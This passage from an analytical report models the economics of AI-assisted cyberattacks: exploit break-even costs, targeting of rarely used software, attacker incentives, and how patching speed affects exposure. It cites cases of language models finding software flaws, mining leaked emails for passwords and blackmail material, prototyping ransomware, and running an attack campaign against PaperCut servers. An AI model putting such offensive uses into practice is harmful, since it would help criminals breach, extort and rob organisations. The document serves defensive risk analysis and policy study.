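The explanations also overlap. AI helps researchers find more flaws, which creates more patches to install, and security teams already at their limit fall further behind. AI could therefore be partly responsible for slower patching even if no attacker used it. An analysis that held the number of flaws constant would leave out this effect.

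It is hard to tell whether an individual attack used AI. The FBI lists signs such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, but conventional software can also react quickly, and attackers can change the names that identify some frameworks. Model developers can search their records for misuse, but those records don't cover models that attackers run on their own machines. Both methods therefore give only a minimum count of attacks that used AI.

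The usual statistics may also measure the wrong thing. According to CISA, the new frameworks let attackers reach more organisations and try more routes into each, but don't change which vulnerabilities they target. If so, the number of exploited flaws could stay level while the number of victims per flaw rose sharply. PaperCut could help test this, because attackers exploited the same two flaws before the AI campaign began. If investigators could establish how many organisations the earlier attacks reached and how many people carried them out, they could compare those figures with what one attacker and several hundred agents achieved.

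## Which targets become worth attacking when exploits are cheap?

Criminals ignore most software flaws, often because an exploit would cost more than it would earn. For someone who attacks for money, developing an exploit pays if

V × m > F,

where V is the number of victims the attacker can expect to reach and break into, m is the average net profit per victim, and F is the fixed cost of the exploit. The attacker breaks even at F ÷ m victims. At $50 per victim, a $20,000 exploit needs 400 victims and a $300 exploit needs 6.

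These costs are illustrative but realistic. *Vulnerability Abundance* cites a study by the research organisation RAND in which a working exploit took a median of 22 days to develop. At eight hours a day and $100 an hour, that comes to $17,600. GPT-5.5's cost per success in *ExploitGym*, with defences off, was a little under $300. Pesoli and colleagues warn that an exploit ready for real attacks will often cost more.

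The $50 profit per victim is an average over all victims, including those who never pay. For example, if the attacker spends $50 on each of 20 victims and one pays $2,000, the net profit is $50 per victim. Cheap exploits matter less where victims are worth more. At $5,000 per victim, four victims cover the cost of even the $20,000 exploit, so attackers already had good reason to develop it.

The condition applies to most recorded attacks on companies. Baksy and Caratelli (2026) report in *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* that about 89% of the attacks on private US firms in one database from 2014 to 2023 had a financial motive. The condition doesn't describe a spy agency's choices, because the agency may pay for an exploit that reaches a single person.

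### Rarely used software

Lowering the threshold from 400 victims to 6 makes many more products worth attacking, because most software has few users. Suppose the number of products with at least n reachable victims is proportional to 1/nᵃ, a common way to describe a long tail. A larger exponent a means small products make up more of the total. The table assumes that no product has more than a million reachable victims.

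| Exponent a | Increase in products worth attacking | Increase in total victims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 8 times as many | 2% |
| 1 | About 67 times as many | 54% |
| 1.5 | About 540 times as many | About 8 times as many |

The number of victims grows much less than the number of products, because each newly profitable product has fewer than 400 victims. With an exponent of 1, security teams would have to worry about 67 times as many products, but the number of victims would rise by only about half. That is an upper limit, since it assumes that every product has a usable flaw and that someone attacks every profitable one.

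In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) use a similar formula to explain why attackers have mostly left rarely used software alone. A program with 10,000 users is probably easier to attack than one with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times easier, so the attacker earns more from the popular program despite its better defences. They argue that language models could change this by finding many simple flaws in programs that no security expert has examined.

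Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers confirmed 19, including three of high severity. Running the model cost $270, or $90 per high-severity flaw. An attacker who made $50 from each victim would recover that $90 with two victims.

However, the model couldn't build working exploits, so the researchers had to check all 54 reports by hand. If each check took an hour at $100, the cost would rise to $1,890 per high-severity flaw. Carlini and colleagues concluded that such attacks were probably not yet profitable, noting that much larger companies pay an average of only $501 for reports of the same type of flaw. The agents in more recent tests build and check exploits themselves, which removes much of the manual work. But an attacker still has to make money from the users of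 an obscure extension, and the experiment didn't test whether that is possible.

Flaws in such software may also go unpatched for a long time. Carlini and colleagues reported the flaws to the developers, but only one replied and released a patch. The attack on the medical-imaging tool MONAI Label shows that AI agents will use a flaw in a specialised product when they come across one, but the attacker may not have been after money.

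### The work-averse attacker

High fixed costs also give attackers a reason to keep using old exploits. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, describe an attacker who already earns money from one exploit and has to decide when to pay for another. The income from the old exploit shrinks as owners patch their systems. The best time to wait before introducing the new exploit is

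T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ)].

Here C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per system, and M is the number of additional systems the new exploit would reach. The patching rate is λ, and δ is the attacker's discount rate, which is higher when the attacker has a stronger preference for money now over money later. The attacker waits longer if the new exploit is expensive and acts sooner if it would reach many additional systems. If the value in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting has no advantage.

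If C/r is 400 and the term subtracted from it is 100, the waiting time is proportional to ln 300. Halving the cost of the exploit reduces this to ln 100, which shortens the wait by only 19%. But once C/r falls to 101, the attacker has no reason to wait. In this model, cheaper exploits therefore shorten the wait only a little at first, then much more as C/r approaches 101. Allodi and colleagues point out that if the cost falls to zero, their attacker becomes the "all-powerful" attacker of traditional security models, who might use any flaw at any time.

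The model makes three predictions about people who attack large numbers of systems:

- They use only one vulnerability per version of a program, because a second exploit would reach the same machines.
- They prefer vulnerabilities that are simple to exploit.
- They are slow to develop exploits for new vulnerabilities.

Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that the security company Symantec had detected on more than a million computers, using data collected in 2013. They compared successive attacks on similar systems, with about 2.3 million observations. As predicted, the second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, found that an exploit typically lasted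 two years before a new one replaced it. Replacement depended on how often the software changed versions, not on how long attackers had known about the next flaw.

In the main exception, attackers used two different flaws in the same version of Internet Explorer, contrary to the model's prediction. The public exploit for one was almost a copy of the exploit for the other, with the code rearranged and the variables renamed, so the additional exploit had taken almost no work to write. This is the most useful result for predicting the effect of AI. It covers only one pair of flaws, but it suggests that attackers will use more of the flaws in a product when exploits take very little work to write.

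The evidence for the model has limits. The results for server software were mixed, and the statistical model explained only about a tenth of the variation in the number of machines attacked. Attackers might instead reuse old exploits because few people have the skill to write new ones, but Allodi and colleagues consider this less likely because many sellers compete in underground markets. Both explanations imply much the same effect from AI, since an AI model that writes exploits reduces both the cost and the skill needed.

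As exploits get cheaper, the prediction that attackers develop new ones slowly should weaken most, because attackers would have less reason to wait. Their preference for simple flaws may last longer, since AI seems to have cut costs most for flaws that were already easy to exploit. The prediction that attackers exploit only one vulnerability per software version should hold up best, because even a free second exploit adds no new victims while the first still works on the same machines.

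Allodi and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to update its software could filter out attacks on the one vulnerability that attackers use. This leaves the other flaws unfixed, which is sensible if a replacement exploit takes months to develop but much riskier if the attacker can switch to another flaw in the same product for a few hundred dollars.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

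A cheap exploit doesn't guarantee a profitable attack. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley argue that most internet users come to no harm each year, despite poor security, because an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average, not just against a few victims. For example, knowing a dog's name might occasionally open its owner's bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the attacker could earn.

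Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds little to the cost, as with spam. If each target requires separate work, the attacker has to find profitable targets without wasting too much effort on the others. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else.

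Such signs are hard to find, so many people who would be profitable victims are not attacked. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who puts work into each target needs targets of above-average value, which are rare. For example, fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth.

Breaking into a computer is also much easier than making money from it. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank can't recover. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice. Herley argues that the shortage of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

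Whether an attack is profitable depends as much on the value of each victim as on the cost of the exploit. Herley cites criminals paying about $100 to $180 for access to a thousand compromised computers in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each. At 15 cents per computer, a $20,000 exploit would need more than 133,000 victims to recover its cost, and a $300 exploit would need 2,000. These prices are more than a decade old and mostly concern home computers, and access to a company's network can be worth far more.

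AI weakens part of this argument. Looking up a dog's name used to take a person's time, and a model can now do it for the cost of some computing. If AI makes research on each victim cheap enough, attackers can scale up some attacks that used to take too much work to repeat, though moving stolen money is still difficult.

### What still limits criminals

The main objection to predictions of a surge in attacks is that exploits were never what criminals lacked most. They also need people who can run an intrusion, extort payment, launder the money and avoid arrest. The best evidence for this is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of an archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels.

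Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI had disrupted the technical side of cybercrime. Most offenders already relied on old exploits and ready-made programs, and beginners found these more useful than AI coding tools. Skilled offenders used AI mainly for ordinary programming. The researchers identify administration, customer management and "cashing out" as major obstacles to growth, and found almost no discussion of AI agents that could take over this work. Since January 2026, forum members have often announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them.

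Competition also limits profits. *Small World* shows mathematically that several attackers pursuing the same victims earn less in total than one attacker would alone. If everyone can build the same $300 exploit, the first group to use it may take most of the money. The break-even condition should therefore count only the victims an attacker can expect to reach before rivals do.

Hughes and colleagues' evidence is strongest for small-time criminals. They didn't study government hackers or serious organised crime, and established groups have little reason to discuss their methods on public forums. The forum data also predate the PaperCut campaign of August 2026, although nobody has reported any income from it.

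Stolen passwords may also be a cheaper way in. If a criminal can buy a working login for $10 per victim, and later costs are the same either way, a $20,000 exploit is cheaper only if it reaches more than 2,000 victims. A $300 exploit only has to reach more than 30. Cheap exploits would therefore replace some use of stolen passwords, so part of the growth in exploitation would come from criminals who would have attacked anyway. Passwords would still be the better choice for small groups of victims, or wherever they are easy to obtain.

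### Fixed cost and cost per victim

A cheaper exploit can't make a victim profitable if extorting and laundering the ransom costs more than the ransom itself. Suppose a small shop would pay a ransom of $100 on average, but extorting and laundering it costs $150. The attacker loses $50 on every shop, even if the exploit is free. If AI cuts that $150 to $80, each shop brings in $20, and a $300 exploit breaks even at 15 victims. A $20,000 exploit would still need 1,000, so cheap exploits and cheaper extortion reinforce each other.

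The effect of AI depends on which of these costs it lowers.

| Cost | Fixed or per victim | Does AI lower it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the exploit | Fixed | Yes, in many tests |
| Finding targets and breaking in | Mostly per victim | Yes, as the PaperCut campaign shows |
| Searching stolen data and writing demands | Per victim | Yes, in laboratory tests |
| Collecting and laundering payments | Per victim | Little evidence so far |
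| Risk of arrest | Rises with the number of victims | Unclear |

Carlini and colleagues used language models to search half a million emails from the energy company Enron for valuable data. One model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, but cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool. A more capable model examined the emails of 150 employees and worked out that one was having an affair, which a criminal could use for blackmail. That analysis cost several thousand dollars, or $20 per employee if the total was $3,000. This is too much to spend on most victims, but it may soon be cheap enough. One later model cost less than a hundredth as much as the original GPT-4 and was better at finding passwords.

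This kind of search could raise attackers' revenue as well as reduce their labour. Ransomware attackers usually make the same threat to everyone, and a victim with good backups can ignore it. A criminal who knows what each victim most wants to keep secret can make a more effective demand.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which a language model searched a test machine, chose how to attack it and wrote a ransom note, for about $0.70 per run. The paper argues that such low costs would make smaller victims profitable. But the test started with the program already on the machine and ended with the note, so the $0.70 doesn't cover breaking in or collecting the ransom, which are harder to automate.

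Using AI agents could raise or lower an attacker's risk of arrest. An attacker who uses them needs fewer accomplices, any of whom might inform the police. But attacking more victims leaves more evidence and attracts more attention, and agents keep detailed records that investigators may find.

A gang's capacity to negotiate can also limit how many ransoms it collects. If it can negotiate with only 20 victims a month, a hundred new exploits won't get it more than 20 ransoms a month. It would use them to reach the 20 most profitable victims, who might well be larger than before. Cheap exploits could then change which organisations the gang attacks without increasing the number of successful extortions. AI that handled the negotiations would relax this limit and make smaller victims worth attacking.

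### More flaws and smaller victims

Cheap exploits should lead attackers to use more flaws, while lower costs per victim should lead them to attack smaller organisations. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda on the economics of AI attacks, doesn't separate these effects. It argues that small businesses and multinationals end up in the same market because the number of attempts an attacker can afford is what matters. That may be true of automated attempts to break in, but revenue still depends on the victim, so attackers who have to work for each payment will still prefer victims who can pay more.

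In Baksy and Caratelli's economic model, attackers choose which size of firm to target, and firms choose how much to spend on defence. Attackers target medium-sized firms most often, because small firms offer little money and large ones are well defended. When attacks become more powerful, attackers concentrate on large firms, whose defences they can now overcome. When finding and reaching targets becomes easier, attacks spread to small and medium-sized firms as well.

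In the model, making targets easier to reach does more economic damage than making attacks more powerful. Doubling the power of attacks reduces total output by 0.75%, while doubling the ease of reaching targets reduces it by almost 2% and nearly doubles the share of firms under attack. The model doesn't include the cost of exploits directly, and AI could cause both changes. However, CISA found that the new attack frameworks help attackers reach more organisations, which is closer to the second change, the one that harms smaller firms.

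Medium-sized firms were already becoming more common victims before AI could build exploits cheaply. In a database that Verizon compiles from contributors' reports, the share of incidents at US companies with roughly 100 to 1,000 employees rose from about 16% in 2010 to nearly 36% in 2022. Some of this increase may reflect changes in who reports incidents. Given the earlier trend, a further rise would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

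VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws rose by only 10% in the first half of 2026, less than the fall in exploit costs might suggest. Attackers may need more time to adopt the new tools, and researchers probably miss many attacks on rarely used products. But the count would probably have risen more if the cost of exploits had been the main limit on crime. The small increase fits better with the view that criminals are still short of ways to turn access into money.

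## How much does exposure grow when exploits come sooner?

Cheap exploits can increase exposure by arriving sooner after a patch, when more systems still lack it, and by letting attackers target vulnerabilities they would otherwise have ignored. In a simple model, an exploit that appears one day after the patch causes about 60% more exposure than one that appears after 30 days, and an even earlier exploit adds almost nothing more. Exposure keeps growing, however, with the number of vulnerabilities exploited, and tripling that number roughly triples exposure.

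### One patch and one exploit

Suppose a vendor releases a patch on day 0 and owners install it at a constant rate b, so that each day about the same proportion of the remaining unpatched systems gets it. The share of systems still unpatched on day t is then exp(−bt), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. If an exploit appears on day T, every system that is still unpatched adds one day of exposure per day from then on. Adding up the unpatched share from day T onwards gives

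exposure per system = exp(−bT) / b.

Here exp(−bT) is the share of systems still unpatched when the exploit arrives, and 1/b is the average time those systems then take to get the patch.

If half of all systems have the patch after 43 days, b is ln 2 ÷ 43, or 0.0161 per day, and 1/b is 62 days. If an exploit appears on day 30, 62% of systems are still unpatched, so the average exposure is 62% of 62 days, or 38 days. If it appears on day 1, 98% are unpatched and the average is 61 days. An exploit on day 0 would raise the average only to 62 days.

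The 43-day figure is illustrative and was not fitted to data. It is Verizon's median time to fix every affected machine, and individual machines usually get the patch sooner.

The effect of an earlier exploit depends heavily on how fast owners patch. The 18-day median in the next table is roughly where Verizon's survival curve for individual machines crosses 50%.

| Median patching time | Exposure if the exploit comes on day 30 | Exposure if it comes on day 1 | Increase |
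|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 8 days | 25 days | 17 days (about 205%) |
| 43 days | 38 days | 61 days | 23 days (60%) |
| 200 days | 260 days | 288 days | 28 days (11%) |

When exploits come sooner, fast patchers' exposure grows the most in proportion, because they used to finish most of their patching before the exploit arrived. Slow patchers were already exposed for most of the year, so earlier exploits make little difference to them. Fast patchers therefore have more reason to worry about this change than their good record might suggest, although they remain far less exposed than slow patchers.

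The ceiling applies only to exploits that come after the patch. When the exploit comes first, there is no patch to install, so each extra day adds a full day of exposure for every system. An exploit seven days before the patch would raise the 62 days of exposure to 69.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) calls the same measure "Risk Mass" and applies it to Follina, a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool that attackers could trigger with a Word document. The average organisation in the data had about 400 vulnerable machines. Attackers had used the flaw for 30 days before its disclosure, which gives 12,000 machine-days of exposure, or 36% of a total of about 33,000. Better patching by the organisation could not have removed that part.

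### More exploited vulnerabilities

Total exposure is the exposure per system multiplied by the number of exploited flaws and the number of systems each one affects. The next table starts with 1,000 published flaws, of which attackers exploit 2%, and 500 vulnerable systems for each exploited flaw. Each later row adds one change to the row above it.

| Change | Exposure per system | Exploited flaws | Total system-days |
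|---|---|---|---|
| None: exploits arrive on day 30 | 38 days | 20 | About 380,000 |
| Exploits arrive on day 1 | 61 days | 20 | About 610,000 |
| Attackers exploit three times as many flaws | 61 days | 60 | About 1.83 million |
| Owners patch five times faster | 11 days | 60 | About 340,000 |

If exploits come sooner and the share of vulnerabilities that are exploited triples, total exposure rises almost fivefold. Patching five times faster, with a median patch time of just under nine days, cuts each system's exposure from 61 days to about 11 and brings the total slightly below its original level.

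The same improvement would have reduced exposure far more against late exploits. If exploits still arrived on day 30, patching five times faster would cut average exposure from 38 days to about one, because owners would have patched over 90% of systems before attackers were ready.

Exposure can also grow more when attackers exploit more flaws than when they exploit the same flaws sooner. If a flaw had an exploit on day 30, an earlier exploit can add at most 24 days of exposure per system, unless it comes before the patch. A flaw that attackers would otherwise have ignored can go from zero to 61 days. If attackers now exploit 2% of flaws, exploiting all of them could in principle increase total exposure fiftyfold, even with no change in timing.

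A tripling would be large compared with recent changes in that share. Qualys counts remotely exploitable flaws that had working exploit code and that attackers had used in real attacks. Their share of all published flaws rose from 0.52% for 2022 to 0.74% for 2025. But the number of published flaws almost doubled in that period, so the number of exploited flaws rose from 131 to 357, nearly the tripling in the example. Exposure depends on that number, not on the percentage. VulnCheck's larger catalogue shows a smaller rise in the number of newly exploited flaws and a fall in their ratio to new records, so Qualys's figures may partly reflect better intelligence.

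The example probably overstates the effect of cheap exploits in one respect, because it assumes that each additional flaw affects as many vulnerable systems as each original one. But cheap exploits mainly make rarely used products worth attacking. If each additional flaw affected 50 systems instead of 500, exploiting three times as many flaws would raise the total by only 20%.

### What the long tail changes

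In the simple model, every system eventually gets the patch. Suppose instead that 20% never do, while the owners of the other 80% patch with the same 43-day median. The total would then grow without limit, so the calculation has to stop somewhere. If p is the share that nobody patches, exposure over one year is

p × (365 − T) + (1 − p) × [exp(−bT) − exp(−365b)] / b.

With an exploit on day 30, average exposure is 97 days, 67 of which come from systems that are never patched. With an exploit on day 1, it is 121 days. The increase of about 24 days is almost the same as before, but it is now only 25% because the starting average is much higher.

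The tail also limits what faster patching can achieve. If owners of the 80% patch five times faster, the average falls from 121 days to 82, a reduction of a third instead of four fifths. With three times as many exploited flaws, total exposure would then be about 2.5 times its original level, so faster patching no longer offsets the two changes. An organisation in this position would also have to replace or disconnect the systems it can't patch.

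Both versions can be checked against real behaviour using data from Qualys. The data show the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that were still open in 2025, with each vulnerability counted separately on each machine.

| Days after the starting point | Exponential model, 43-day median | Same model, 20% never patched | Qualys, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 89% | 91% | 68.1% |
| 28 | 64% | 71% | 35.0% |
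| 91 | 23% | 38% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 5% | 24% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 0.3% | 20% | 9.0% |

Owners patch faster than the exponential model predicts in the first weeks and more slowly afterwards. One reason for the mismatch is that the data combine very different equipment. Qualys reports median patching times consistently under 14 days for office computers and similar devices, but 232 days for a flaw in Cisco's network operating system. No single rate b can describe both. The 20% tail is too pessimistic for these vulnerabilities, although it may suit an organisation with many old systems.

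Joining the published points with straight lines gives an estimate that doesn't depend on either formula. Exposure over a year is about 53 days if an exploit appears on day 30 and about 69 days if it appears on day 1, an increase of roughly 30%. About half of the 69 days come after day 91, by which time owners have patched almost 80% of the instances. The estimate uses only the shape of the Qualys curve, because Qualys counts days from when CISA lists a flaw, and attackers have already exploited it by then.

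An exponential curve with the same median as the real data would give an increase of about 205%. The real data give a smaller increase entirely because of their long tail, so an estimate based on the median alone may exaggerate the effect of faster exploits several times over.

### Lohn and Jackson's model

In the simple model, the exploit appears on a single fixed day. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, replaced that day with a curve of when exploits appear, since some flaws have exploits within a day and others never do. They also included the time needed to write a patch. Their day 0 is the day of disclosure, and they considered only the 22% of vulnerabilities that had no patch then. They took the data for each stage from earlier studies and fitted a formula.

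| Stage | Share complete by day t | Time to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the patch | 1 − exp[−(t/18.2)^0.57] | About 10 days |
| Installing it after release | 1 − exp(−t/144) | 100 days |
| Developing an exploit | 0.135 × t^0.349 × exp(−0.00079t) | About 50 days |

The exponent, 0.57, is below 1, so developers are most likely to write a patch soon after disclosure and less likely the longer a flaw has waited. The exploit curve starts at 13.5% on day 1 and levels off near 80% because some flaws never get an exploit.

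Owners can install a patch only after the vendor has written it, so the model adds the two delays. It then multiplies the share of systems still unpatched by the share of flaws with an exploit. The resulting exploitable share peaks at 41% on day 55, when about 78% of systems are unpatched and 52% of flaws have an exploit. It is lower before then because exploits are still scarce, and it falls afterward because owners patch faster than new exploits appear. After a year, 8.5% of systems are still exploitable.

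Lohn and Jackson then changed one stage at a time. According to their CSET policy brief, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022), writing patches instantly would lower the peak by about 13%, while installing them five times faster would lower it by about 25%. The difference is much larger by day 100, when instant patch writing reduces the exploitable share by about 20%, while faster installation cuts it to roughly a quarter of what it would otherwise be, judging from the fitted curves. The brief calls the second effect a "400 percent" decrease, but a share can't fall by more than 100%.

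Faster installation helps more than faster patch writing because installation causes most of the delay. Eliminating the ten or so days that a typical patch takes to write would help less than cutting the time owners take to install it from 100 days to 20. For the 78% of vulnerabilities that have a patch on the day of disclosure, faster patch writing would save no time.

If attackers could write every exploit instantly, the exploitable share at day 100 would be 60% higher than in the original model. If vendors could also write every patch instantly, it would still be 30% higher. Equal progress in writing code therefore favours attackers in this model, because they can use an exploit as soon as it is written, while users still have to install a patch before it protects them.

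The 60% matches the simple model's result only by coincidence. By day 100, 62% of flaws in the original model have an exploit, and instant exploit writing raises this to 100%, which is 1.6 times as many. The increase at that point comes from flaws that previously had no exploit, not from exploits that would have appeared anyway arriving earlier. In Lohn and Jackson's scenario, cheap exploits both arrive sooner and become more numerous, and most of the lasting harm comes from the larger number.

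### Which inputs are out of date

The data behind the three curves come from studies published between 2015 and 2018. The exploit curve has probably changed most. On that curve, it takes about 50 days for half of all flaws to have an exploit, whereas Quantro's agents took a median of 11 minutes for the flaws they could exploit. The installation curve also looks too slow for the vulnerabilities that matter most. It shows 82% of systems still unpatched after 28 days, compared with 35% in the 2025 data for known exploited flaws. After a year, however, the figures are close, at 8% and 9%. The older study covered vulnerabilities in general, so the comparison doesn't prove that owners now patch faster.

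Lohn and Jackson also used public exploit code to measure when attackers are ready. They took the dates from a study of ExploitDB, a public archive of exploits, and compared them with dates from a private exploit developer whose records RAND had studied. The two curves agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Lohn and Jackson had no count of the flaws that the private developer had left without an exploit. They chose the number, about 80, that made the curves fit best.

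Archived exploit code may never have been used in an attack, and attackers can exploit flaws that have no public code. Lohn and Jackson's curve also rises to almost 80%, while the Cyentia Institute found exploit code for only 6.5% of vulnerabilities, so the curve describes flaws far more likely than average to get an exploit. If it levelled off at 6.5%, the peak would be about 3% rather than 41%. The timing and the comparison between faster patch writing and faster installation are therefore more useful than the height of the peak.

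Zero-days are missing altogether, since the exploit curve starts at disclosure, although they made up most of the exploited flaws in Mandiant's data.

### When every rate rises together

The models so far follow one vulnerability at a time, so they don't account for owners running out of staff. In a queueing model, vulnerabilities compete for the same limited patching capacity. Yun and colleagues, whose equation for the backlog of open vulnerabilities appeared earlier, used their queueing model to study what happens if AI speeds up everything.

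In their example, five vulnerabilities arrive per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit more as the backlog grows. When the researchers made arrivals, patching and exploitation all four times faster, the backlog stayed the same size, but successful exploits rose from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time because attackers exploited the same share of four times as many new vulnerabilities. When only arrivals and exploitation sped up, successful exploits rose to 13.23 per unit of time.

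These rates are best treated as rough, because the reported 13.23 exploits per unit of time is too low for a stable system. In the model, a vulnerability leaves the backlog only when someone patches or exploits it. If 20 arrive per unit of time and defenders patch at most 2.5, at least 17.5 must be exploited, or the backlog would keep growing. The same calculation still gives an increase in exploits, from 2.5 to 17.5, so the direction of the result doesn't change.

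### When attackers attract more attackers

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, models attackers who can exploit the same vulnerability many times. It measures time from when a vulnerability comes into existence. Defenders discover the vulnerability at rate δ, or after an average time of 1/δ, and put it in a queue. New vulnerabilities arrive at rate γ and defenders can patch them at rate μ, so the spare patching capacity, μ − γ, determines how long a vulnerability waits. A team that can patch 100 vulnerabilities a week clears its queue much faster when 50 arrive each week than when 95 do.

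Meanwhile, attackers gather. New ones arrive independently at rate λ₀, and each active attacker attracts others at rate λ, perhaps because news of a working exploit spreads. Each attacker exploits the vulnerability at rate θ and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at the net rate κ = λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per vulnerability before defenders patch it is

(θλ₀/κ) × [(g − 1)/κ − 1/(μ − γ) − 1/δ],

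where g = δ(μ − γ) / [(μ − γ − κ)(δ − κ)].

This is valid only if κ is smaller than both δ and μ − γ. As κ approaches either limit, the denominator of g approaches zero and the expected number of exploits rises sharply. At or beyond that limit, the expected number is unbounded.

The number of attackers grows exponentially over time, while the chance that a vulnerability is still unpatched shrinks exponentially. If the number of attackers grows faster than that chance shrinks, the few vulnerabilities that stay unpatched for a very long time attract so many exploits that the average number per vulnerability grows without limit. Most vulnerabilities still have a modest number of exploits. In reality, the average can't grow forever, because the number of attackers and targets is finite.

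Defenders have to stay ahead in both discovery and patching, so excelling at only one doesn't help. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best way to divide a fixed total capacity between discovery and patching is to make the discovery rate equal to the spare patching capacity.

In the main example, attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Both defences outpace the attackers, who exploit the average vulnerability 34 times. If the capabilities of both sides double, attacker growth rises to 0.55, which exceeds the new discovery rate of 0.50, and the expected number of exploits becomes unbounded.

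Cosandal and colleagues double the rates at which new attackers arrive and attract others, and the rates of discovery and patching. They hold constant the rate at which vulnerabilities appear and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. Doubling every rate would preserve the inequality. The next table shows the results of doubling only some of them. The last two columns are calculations with the same formula.

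| | Starting values | Doubling in the paper | Every rate doubled | Every rate doubled except vulnerability arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability arrivals (γ) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| Patching (μ) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Discovery by defenders (δ) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Independent arrivals of attackers (λ₀) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Attraction by each attacker (λ) | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
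| Exploitation and departure (θ) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Attacker growth (λ − θ) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Spare patching capacity (μ − γ) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per vulnerability | 34 | Unbounded | 34 | About 6.6 |

Doubling every rate leaves the number of exploits at 34 per vulnerability, although there are twice as many vulnerabilities, as in the model by Yun and colleagues. The paper's result depends on attackers arriving faster without leaving faster. Their net growth rate is then almost four times as high, because 0.25 is subtracted from 0.80 instead of 0.40. If attackers also worked and left twice as fast, while vulnerabilities appeared at the same rate as before, the number of exploits would fall to about 6.6 and defenders would be better off.

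Whether equal progress favours attackers in this model therefore depends on how long an attacker keeps using a vulnerability, which the paper does not measure. The assumption that an attacker leaves after one exploit is also unrealistic for automated campaigns. In the PaperCut case, a single attacker used the same flaws against at least 440 servers. In the model, a faster attacker leaves sooner and attracts fewer others, so for some values, raising θ lowers the expected number of exploits.

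With the starting values, spare patching capacity only slightly exceeds attacker growth, so raising the attraction rate by a tenth, from 0.40 to 0.44, increases the expected number of exploits from 34 to about 223. An organisation with little spare capacity could therefore seem to cope for years and then do much worse after a small increase in the number of attackers.

Two assumptions create the sharp boundary between a finite and an unbounded expected number of exploits. One is that attackers' interest can grow for as long as the flaw stays open. Cosandal and colleagues also test a version in which interest fades, and there the expected number is always finite. Verizon's data fit this version for some flaws, but not for those that attackers keep using for years.

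The other assumption is that very long patching delays are rare, but Yun and colleagues' data contradict this because their repair times are heavy-tailed. If that tail continued indefinitely, any steady exponential growth in attackers would make the average infinite, however fast defenders patched most vulnerabilities. The queueing model therefore supports the same priority as the one-year calculation, which is to deal with the systems that stay unpatched longest.

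### What the models leave out

Exposure counts the days on which an attack is possible, whether or not one happens. It is a reasonable guide to harm if attackers arrive at random, because a system exposed for 60 days then runs about twice the risk of one exposed for 30. But an automated attacker may try every reachable system as soon as the exploit works. Harm then depends on how many systems are unpatched that day, and it hardly matters how long the last ones take to be patched.

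In the Qualys patching curve, about 83% of instances are still open on day 1 and about 35% on day 30. An attacker who tries every system once would therefore find 2.4 times as many open on day 1 as on day 30, although starting on day 1 raises total exposure over the year by only 30%. Faster patching also helps less against this attacker than the fall in total exposure would imply. With a median patching time of 43 days, 98% of systems are unpatched on day 1, and patching five times faster reduces this only to 92%. On day 4, when the AI campaign against PaperCut began, faster patching would reduce the share from 94% to 72%. To escape such an attacker, owners would need to patch within hours or block access until they could patch.

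The simple model and Lohn and Jackson's both leave out such blocking measures. They count a system as fully exposed until someone patches it, even if a firewall stops the exploit, the vulnerable service is switched off, or attackers have no route to the machine. Qualys, which sells a tool for testing this, argues that organisations spend time on flaws that other protections already block. The models also err in the other direction, by counting a patched system as safe even if an intruder got in earlier and is still there.

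The calculations also treat each system as separate, but an intruder who takes over one machine can often use it to reach others. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) adds these connections to a queueing model. In the model, a compromised system raises the risk to the systems that depend on it, and raises it more if they have a larger backlog of unpatched flaws. Compromise keeps spreading on its own if it passes between systems faster than defenders contain it. In that case, a single unpatched machine with administrator access to a whole network matters far more than its days of exposure would indicate.

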